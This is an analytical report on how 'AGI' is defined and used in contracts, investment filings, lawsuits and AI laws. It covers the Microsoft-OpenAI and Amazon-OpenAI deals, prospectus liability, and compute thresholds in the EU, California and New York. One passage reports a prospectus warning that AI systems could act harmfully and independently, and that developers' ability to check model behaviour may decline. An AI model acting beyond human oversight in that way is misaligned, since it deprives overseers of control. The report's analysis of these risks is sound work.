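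Two months later, the definition no longer had a financial effect. Under the terms of 27 April 2026, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its sales until the end of 2030, however far its technology advances, but a cap now limits the total. The percentage is 20, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire cites The Information's report that the cap is $38 billion. The companies published neither number. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider.

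Microsoft (2026) said the change was meant to simplify the partnership, and listed "flexibility, certainty" among its aims. Microsoft did not say in the announcement whether AGI is near, far away or already here. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, concluded that the until-AGI condition was gone.

The April summary covers Microsoft's licence for models and products but omits the research rights and the panel they had depended on. OpenAI said in September 2026 that no contractual trigger remained, which implies that the research rights no longer depend on the panel, although the companies have not published the text of the agreement. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies were revising the partnership "again", but the change it described, the loss of exclusivity, was already in the April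 terms.

The April amendment visibly changed only one of the contract's AGI terms, the consequence of reaching AGI. The definition of AGI, whatever it was on 26 April, could have stayed in the text the next day without costing either company any revenue share.

### What a declaration was worth

A worked example shows how much money each amendment shifted. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to B2B News (2026), and 20% of that is about $2.6 billion. The clause mattered because of later, larger sums, so suppose, for easy arithmetic, that OpenAI sells $50 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. At 20%, Microsoft receives $10 billion a year, or $40 billion over the four years. Now suppose OpenAI declares AGI on the last day of 2026, and four-fifths of its sales afterwards come from the new system.

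Under the 2023 terms, a successful AGI declaration by OpenAI's board would have ended Microsoft's access to the new system and its share of the revenue from it. Microsoft would still have collected 20% of the remaining $10 billion in sales, or $2 billion a year. OpenAI would have kept an extra $8 billion a year, $32 billion in all. But Microsoft could have sued. If a court was equally likely to side with either company, the declaration would have been worth about $16 billion to OpenAI before legal costs, and both companies would have had good reason to settle for about that much. If OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval under the profit test, the declaration would have been worth nothing unless Microsoft approved.

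Under the October 2025 terms, an AGI declaration affected payments only if it was verified, in which case it ended the revenue share. OpenAI would then have kept the full $10 billion a year. Microsoft would have lost less than OpenAI gained, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. If each dollar OpenAI kept made the company worth a dollar more, Microsoft would have recovered $2.7 billion a year through its shares, for a net loss of $7.3 billion a year.

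Under the April 2026 terms, a declaration of AGI does not affect the payments. OpenAI pays 20% of qualifying sales until the end of 2030 or until it reaches the cap. With a cap of $38 billion, the payments stop once qualifying sales reach $190 billion. At $50 billion a year, that takes almost four years if counting starts in January 2027.

| Terms in force | Revenue share, 2027–2030, with no declaration | Revenue share after a declaration at the end of 2026 | Value of the declaration to OpenAI |
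|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, board's declaration stands | $40 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| 2023, Microsoft's approval needed and refused | $40 billion | $40 billion | nothing |
| October 2025, panel verifies | $40 billion | nothing | $40 billion |
| October 2025, panel refuses | $40 billion | $40 billion | nothing |
| April 2026 | $38 billion | $38 billion | nothing |

The example leaves out the licence and the research rights, which may have been worth more than the payments. It also simplifies the October terms. OpenAI would make its payments "over a longer period of time" under those terms, so Microsoft might still have received some money owed from earlier years after verification. Outsiders can't check the example against Microsoft's accounts. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026,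 but that figure combines the revenue share with other commercial arrangements.

With twice the sales, verification under the October terms would have been worth $80 billion over the same four years. As OpenAI's sales grew, it therefore had more to gain from a favourable ruling and Microsoft had more reason to contest one, whether or not OpenAI's systems were any closer to meeting the definition. By 2026, the sums involved would have made it uncomfortable to leave the decision to a panel with no published members or criteria.

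The cap ends OpenAI's payments at a set dollar amount, whereas verification would have ended them through a judgment that AGI had been reached. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimated that the cap would take effect around 2028, and calculated that OpenAI could not break even in time without it. Vested Finance's *OpenAI Is Going Public. But Here's the Complicated Part* says that OpenAI had earlier projected payments of $135 billion. The blog misdates the April renegotiation to May, so its figure should be treated with caution, but if the figure is right, the cap was worth far more to OpenAI than most declarations in the example.

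### Leverage or clarity

One explanation for this history is that each change benefited the company with more leverage at the time. In 2019 OpenAI got a favourable clause because Microsoft thought it would never matter. In 2023, when Microsoft was providing $10 billion, it gained a test tied to investors' profits and the right to approve the result. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. By April 2026 OpenAI had other investors and cloud providers to turn to, and it won a cap on its payments and an end to Microsoft's exclusivity.

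The other explanation is that each change replaced an unworkable term with a clearer one. This fits April 2026 best. A court can check dates, percentages and a dollar cap, and both companies gave something up to get them. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but no longer risked losing its income to an AGI declaration, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early. Both chief executives had also belittled the concept. The Decoder noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a deal that depended on it.

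The need for clarity explains the earlier amendments better than one might expect. A judge would struggle to decide whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, but could easily establish whether Microsoft had approved a finding or a panel had verified one. Hart and Moore's theory predicts that contracts will replace the first kind of test with the second. It doesn't determine who gets to decide, however, and that choice reflects bargaining power. The 2023 amendment required Microsoft's approval, though requiring an outside expert's could have been just as clear.

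Timing also supports the leverage explanation. The contract's definition was as vague in 2019 as in 2025, and noticing this required no new evidence. The companies revised it when one wanted money or consent from the other, and they cited no test result or change in AI capabilities for any of the revisions. If the press reports are accurate, the 2023 change fairly clearly meets this report's definition of strategic redefinition. The October 2025 change is mixed. An outside panel was a real improvement on a board ruling on its own company's contract, but the companies did not specify the panel's members or criteria. The April 2026 change looks more like an ordinary commercial settlement in which both sides gave something up to remove a risk.

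An arm's-length bargain is also less troubling than a party quietly moving a line that binds only itself. Microsoft and OpenAI each had lawyers, and each could refuse. The harder question is how the deal affected people who took no part in it. OpenAI's stated mission was that AGI should benefit everyone, and the Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that it began as a nonprofit for that purpose. The clause had kept AGI out of Microsoft's commercial rights. When the companies extended those rights past AGI, they traded away a protection intended for the public.

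## Investment filings and lawsuits in which AGI is a term

On 27 February 2026, the day Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI still stood, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Press reports had already suggested that most of the money might depend on AGI. As a listed company, Amazon filed the main terms with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Outsiders could read much of the contract the same day, whereas Microsoft's 2019 contract took almost seven years to become public.

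### Amazon's second payment

Amazon promised $15 billion at the end of March and another $35 billion later. Under its *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter governing the second payment, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and two events would require it to buy them all.

The letter calls one of these a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon blacked out. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. The other event was a public listing of OpenAI's shares. Amazon had to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a listing or five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement, whichever came later. The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028, or sooner if the two companies ended a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement.

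Amazon's price per share was fixed, so the funding event mattered mostly if OpenAI's value fell. If the value doubled, $35 billion would buy shares worth $70 billion, and Amazon would buy them without being forced to. If it fell by 40%, the same shares would be worth $21 billion, and Amazon would not buy them at a $14 billion loss unless one of the two events forced it to. So if the hidden milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have gained most from a low threshold when investors were unimpressed by its technology.

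The published text names no expert or panel to decide whether the event has happened. OpenAI would send the notice, and if Amazon disagreed, the dispute would go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which heard the Auris and Alexion cases. The companies also agreed that an ambiguous term should not be read against whichever of them drafted it, which removes a rule judges sometimes use to choose between two reasonable readings.

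During the negotiations, The Information reported that the $35 billion from Amazon could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the SEC, refers to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", which suggests an achievement but could equally mean a sales figure. Amazon said in its press release that the money would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

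Altman appeared to deny the report, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this to mean that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But Altman explicitly ruled out only deals that end at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's did, while The Information had described a payment that AGI would trigger. He may have meant to deny both.

The filing does not show whether AGI was the milestone. Amazon also blacked out the definition of a "Specified Event", which could suspend its duty to pay, along with several conditions tied to the companies' commercial agreements. An AGI term could be in any of these passages or in none. The Information's sources could also have accurately described a draft that the companies later changed.

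Amazon said the omitted text was "not material" and was of a type it keeps confidential, the two conditions SEC rules set for leaving terms out of a filed contract. Yet it reported the agreement as a whole under the SEC's heading for material agreements. The two positions are compatible because materiality depends on what Amazon's shareholders would find important, and $35 billion is only about 1.25% of a company worth roughly $2.8 trillion. A definition can be immaterial to them and still be very important to anyone studying how AI companies define AGI.

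Amazon has since paid all the money. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed on 31 July 2026 that it had invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June. It did not explain why. The listing cannot have forced the payment, because that duty would have begun only after OpenAI published a registration statement, which it had not done. A funding event would normally have required Amazon to buy every remaining share at once, so the partial purchase in the second quarter looks voluntary. The final purchase could have been voluntary or required by a funding event.

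A Financial Times report suggests that Amazon paid voluntarily. According to 张's Chinese summary of the report, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, OpenAI had neither gone public nor made the required technical breakthrough. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April. The new terms loosened Microsoft's near-exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud services and let Amazon formally supply OpenAI with computing. If so, the milestone did not trigger the payment, and its timing depended on a commercial obstacle that Amazon's public summary never mentioned.

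### AGI in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is a prospectus, the document investors are supposed to read before buying. SEC rules require the prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but it excluded initial public offerings.

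These rules don't require a company to define AGI or use the term, but they make careless use expensive. Suppose a company sells shares at $100 after writing that it believes its latest model is AGI. The price falls to $60 when investors learn that the model fell well short of AGI in the company's own tests. Buyers could claim up to $40 a share. Calling the statement a belief gives the company little protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. A court would want to know about an internal scale like the one OpenAI drafted in 2024, which placed most of its models at the lowest level.

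OpenAI does not appear to have published its own prospectus yet. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported on 8 June 2026 that the company had submitted a confidential S-1 but had not decided when to list, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In August, 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, said that the listing process was expected to start in 2027. The SEC requires a company to release its S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Investors may then be able to see from the drafts whether OpenAI changed its description of AGI during the SEC's review.

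Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when that company went public. Neither account mentions a definition of AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI".

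The warnings journalists quoted describe trends rather than a threshold. Anthropic wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" as they become more autonomous, and that progress could outrun its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline". An investor learns more from these statements than from a claim that AGI is near, because each describes something the models do, but no event would show that one of the warnings had come true.

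In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing differently from most reporters. Mills called the filing's risk factors some of the most extreme in history, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mentioned the danger to humanity only briefly and was trying to sound like a normal company. He identified the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human help. Anthropic reportedly told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Many people would treat AI that could do this as a sign that AGI had arrived or was close, and Anthropic presents it as a commercial necessity.

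Anthropic's business plan is better evidence of what the company believes than its risk factors are. Shareholders sue companies over risks they failed to mention and seldom over risks they exaggerated, so lawyers have good reason to make the list long. The State of AI, a newsletter, notes that warnings about AI had long carried little downside for Anthropic, since they set it apart as the safety-conscious company, but that they carry legal liability in a prospectus. That liability is mainly for saying too little about risks. A company takes a greater legal risk by overstating the importance of its business plan than by exaggerating the risks it faces.

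### The profit cap and the promise to stop competing

Until October 2025, OpenAI limited how much its investors could receive. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors at 100 times what they put in and expected lower caps for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which it expected to happen if it built AGI. It also warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and suggested that they think of their investment as something like a donation.

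The cap served part of the purpose of an AGI clause without requiring a definition of AGI. It used a sum of money, which an accountant could check, to decide when the public's share should begin. The 2023 Microsoft contract reportedly used the same sum, about $100 billion, as the test for AGI itself.

OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in its October 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. As a simplified example, suppose investors' caps had added up to $300 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $350 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the caps, compared with $91 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.7 trillion under the caps, compared with $520 billion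 now, before counting any extra shares.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share with $300 billion of caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $350 billion | $50 billion | $91 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $520 billion |

In this example, the two structures pay the nonprofit the same amount at about $405 billion. The nonprofit does better under the new structure if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Above $405 billion, the restructuring moved money from the nonprofit to the other shareholders, and the amount grows with OpenAI's success. The caps had protected the public mainly if OpenAI built something like AGI, which is also the case in which the change cost the nonprofit most. OpenAI defended the change by saying that a capped structure had become too complicated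 for a company that needed to raise far more money.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based, could have challenged the restructuring but let it proceed on conditions. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. These powers apply to any model, so nobody has to establish that a system is AGI before using them, although the mission still refers to AGI.

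The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it build AGI depends on a threshold. Outsiders can't easily enforce the promise, because OpenAI made it in a statement of principles that no rival signed. To apply the threshold, OpenAI would also have to forecast the rival's chance of success with unreleased technology, or trust the rival's own forecast.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the help that OpenAI's Charter promises to a rival close to AGI. Anthropic's founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Ortutay, and its business plan is to have AI improve itself. OpenAI could still answer that Anthropic isn't close enough, isn't ahead, or doesn't share its values. The Charter gives nobody else a say in these judgments, so the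 promise carries little risk for OpenAI.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in a California state court in February 2024. His complaint claimed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, was already AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, so Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4 fell outside it.

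Microsoft and OpenAI had each seemed likely to argue over AGI to keep something they already had. Musk had no rights under their contract, but he had started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and a ruling that took GPT-4 away from Microsoft would have hurt his strongest competitors. He stood to gain from a low threshold for AGI, although he also said he was defending the charitable purpose for which he had donated money.

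The complaint relied partly on GPT-4's exam results, including a bar exam score near the top tenth of test takers. It also cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early version of AGI. The exams were weak evidence that GPT-4 met the Charter's definition, which concerns work rather than tests, and the researchers had called that early version "still incomplete". The 2019 contract, which was still secret when Musk sued, made his case harder because it required a "highly autonomous system", and GPT-4 mostly answered one prompt at a time.

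OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI because people still did vastly more of the economy's work. The Charter's test is instead whether a system outperforms people. The amount of work a system does depends on how many employers have adopted it, so a system better than any accountant would do none of the economy's accounting on the day of its release.

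Musk also criticized OpenAI's board, which was responsible for deciding when AGI had been reached and whose membership had changed after it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. The complaint alleged that the new directors lacked the expertise to decide independently and had reason to delay a decision for Microsoft's benefit. It contained little evidence of their motives, but it identified a weakness in the 2023 terms. Under those terms, the board never had to explain why it had not declared AGI, and the public had no way to demand a decision.

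Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on any of this, and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the 2026 trial, the dispute had become mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. No ruling in the litigation appears to have decided whether GPT-4, or any later model, is AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified at the trial that the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI, according to TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026), which appears to reproduce The Verge's coverage. He said that OpenAI's models were "smart and capable" but not yet "fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them.

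Brockman did not say what the 80 percent measured. If he meant that OpenAI's models outperform people at 80 percent of economically valuable work, they had already passed the Charter's threshold, since 80 percent is "most". If he meant that 80 percent of the necessary research was done, the figure depends on how hard the last fifth will be, which nobody knows. His explanation suggests a third meaning, that the models are nearly good enough but lack access to other software and to workplaces. The Charter doesn't mention such access, so if this is what he meant, he had added a condition to OpenAI's definition.

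The estimate also suited OpenAI's position. Saying that a model was already AGI would have supported Musk's original argument, while saying that AGI was far off would have disappointed investors as the company prepared to list its shares. Brockman may have given his honest view, and the oath gave him some reason to. But an oath is a better check on facts than on estimates, because a prosecutor could hardly prove that a witness did not believe his own estimate of 80 percent.

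Lawyers for both sides choose the facts that help their client, and a plaintiff can allege something without evidence and drop the allegation later, as Musk did. Court cases are still useful to outsiders because each side can make the other produce documents, and some of these, like Microsoft's 2019 contract, become public exhibits. Amazon's funding event may stay secret for longer because Amazon has paid in full, so neither company has a reason to go to court over what the milestone was.

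## The thresholds that laws use, and who shaped them

Legislators have to publish their thresholds, and often the earlier drafts too, so outsiders can see how a legal threshold changed, whereas Amazon could redact the milestone in its contract with OpenAI. No law in force appears to impose requirements on an AI company because it has built AGI. The laws that bind these companies mostly base their thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue.

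### Where AGI appears in American law

Congress put the term AGI into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until April 2026 to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior officers and officials. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and study whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI. The department must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

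Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" in this section, but not AGI. The missing definition does little harm because no provision in the section takes effect when a system reaches AGI. The committee's work is to study and plan, and the duties fall only on the Defense Department and are the same whether AGI is ten years away or already here. An earlier Senate bill, listed in Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, would have named the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final name omits AGI, but the committee's duties still mention it.

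Some bills do define the most advanced AI. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people "across most domains or tasks", and potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Without the last condition, this would be a fair definition of AGI.

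The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would base companies' duties on the amount of computation used in training, not on that definition. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme if they trained a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refused. The sponsors left the term itself, which is vague, for government researchers to study.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw systems that "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability, but a system that only matched people would meet this definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban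 as covering AI that "exceeds human cognition". That is what most readers would expect the word to mean, but it is narrower than the sponsors' own summary.

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders announced the proposed ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that Greg Brockman said could qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the ban might cover a model already on sale. Under such a ban, a company would have a strong reason to deny in court that it had reached AGI, even if it gained from telling investors that it had.

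People who want to stop the most advanced AI development gain from a wide definition, just as companies usually gain from a narrow one. Casar also highlighted a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people, modify a system's own functions or help design weapons. The capacity to deceive has no obvious minimum level, so the ban could cover models far short of superintelligence.

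### What laws count in place of AGI

Most AI laws set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know the figure roughly in advance, regulators can check it against records, and a large training run costs so much that few companies attempt one. An AGI threshold would have none of these advantages. Lawmakers hope that compute tracks ability closely enough to identify the models worth regulating.

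The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that lead to this label once its training uses more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, according to SpringLex's *Article 51*.

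The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, sometimes before training ends, but it can then contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. It can amend the compute figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission writes and the European Parliament or the member states can block.

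California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure. Any company that trains a model above that threshold must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety policy and follow it. The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Only the legislature can change the thresholds, but a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

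The figure of 10²⁶ operations came from two earlier attempts at regulation. President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and allowed the Commerce Department to change the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million.

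Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. His objection applied equally to both bills, so it can't explain why he signed only one. The duties they imposed probably mattered more. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

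Congress may replace the state thresholds with a federal one. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, also starts at 10²⁶ operations and adds two tiers based on revenue and spending.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duty above it | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Report training and safety tests to the government | Commerce Department |
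| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost | Safety plan, means of shutdown, liability for catastrophic harm | A state agency, for the compute figure, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, which the developer can contest | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure, incident reports, published safety policy | Legislature |
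| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Legislature, with a new state office writing rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Published safety policy, audits, outside assessment for the largest developers | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

### How a strong model can stay below the threshold

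Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. For years, most of the compute went into pretraining, and bigger runs made better models. Total compute was therefore a reasonable guide to ability, but that relationship has since weakened.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. According to Epoch, OpenAI got more improvement for its money by giving a smaller model extra training after pretraining. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to avoid a legal threshold, and the company was easily large enough for the laws to cover it anyway.

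Suppose a company trains an older model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations of pretraining and 10²⁵ of further training, then a better one with 4 × 10²⁵ of each. The older model's total of 2.1 × 10²⁶ passes the American threshold, but the newer model's total of 8 × 10²⁵ doesn't. If the company later updates the newer model twice, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations each time, its total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. A routine update would then bring the model under the law, which hadn't covered it when it became the company's best.

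California's lawmakers and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act counted fine-tuning and other later training towards a model's cumulative computing total. That closes the most obvious gap, but the total still excludes the computing a model uses to answer a question, and a model given an hour to work on a problem can solve some that it can't solve in a minute. The total also doesn't account for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

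Europe has had the opposite problem. Its negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available and few others came near that figure. By May 2026, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it, according to a secondhand report, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens more within months. Many of these models are ordinary by current standards, so a threshold meant to single out the most dangerous models increasingly covers models that are just large.

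A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover too many weak models and miss a strong one at the same time, and raising or lowering it makes one of these errors worse. The European Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model regardless of its compute, but the American state laws don't give regulators this power.

The FRONTIER Act would make the American problem harder to fix. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but could only raise them. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a threshold, since more harmless projects will cross it. More efficient algorithms can be a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model then needs fewer operations, but lowering it would take a new act of Congress.

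### How New York's threshold moved

The RAISE Act is the best recent case for tracing a threshold through its drafts. The version that New York's legislature passed in mid-2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's output. Distillation needed its own test because it can reproduce much of a large model's ability at a small compute cost. JD Supra gives that test as a compute cost above $5 million.

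The duties in that version applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one covered model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the approval memo in which she set out her concerns. For some weeks, the signed law and the expected amendment had different thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the act's scope as developers with more than $100 million in compute spending, which matches the text the legislature had passed. Andrews,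 in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, gave it as companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which matches the later amendment.

Lawmakers introduced that amendment the day before their 2026 session opened, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It replaced the spending test for a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act also follows California's law on which models it covers, and that law has no separate test for distilled models. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

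The final text cut the fines, but it narrowed coverage for some companies and widened it for others. A start-up that has spent $400 million on compute and earns $60 million a year would have been a large developer under the original text, but has only the lighter duties under the final one. An established company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a 10²⁶ model for $90 million would have fallen outside the original cost test, but the final text puts it in the group with the most duties. Companies of the second kind should become more common as computing gets cheaper, so the original threshold would have covered less over time without any amendment.

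The reduced fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that Hochul had preferred a flat $1 million penalty, so the bill's sponsors seem to have won back the higher fine for repeat violations. New York also kept stricter deadlines than California's for reporting incidents.

Andrews wrote that the changes came after "pressure from the technology industry" met the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The industry did gain from the result, since start-ups escaped the heaviest duties and the largest companies got smaller fines and could prepare for two states at once. But California had also enacted SB 53 in September 2025, between the New York legislature's vote and the governor's signature, which gave New York a good reason to prefer matching definitions. This explains the revenue test better than it explains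 the fines, because a company can easily follow the same safety rules in two states with different penalties.

Nobody announced new evidence about which models were dangerous, either. The signs that distinguish honest revision from strategic redefinition are mixed in this case. Companies with a stake in the change pressed for it and gained from it, but elected officials made it in public and could give a reason that others can check. Dropping the distillation test is harder to justify, because without it the law does not address a known weakness of counting compute.

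### Requests in Brussels and Washington

France and Germany pushed to raise the 10²⁵ threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who often warns about its dangers, also supported revising it and adding a way for developers to rebut the classification. Because the governments and Bengio have such different concerns, their agreement is better evidence that the threshold was out of date than either request alone.

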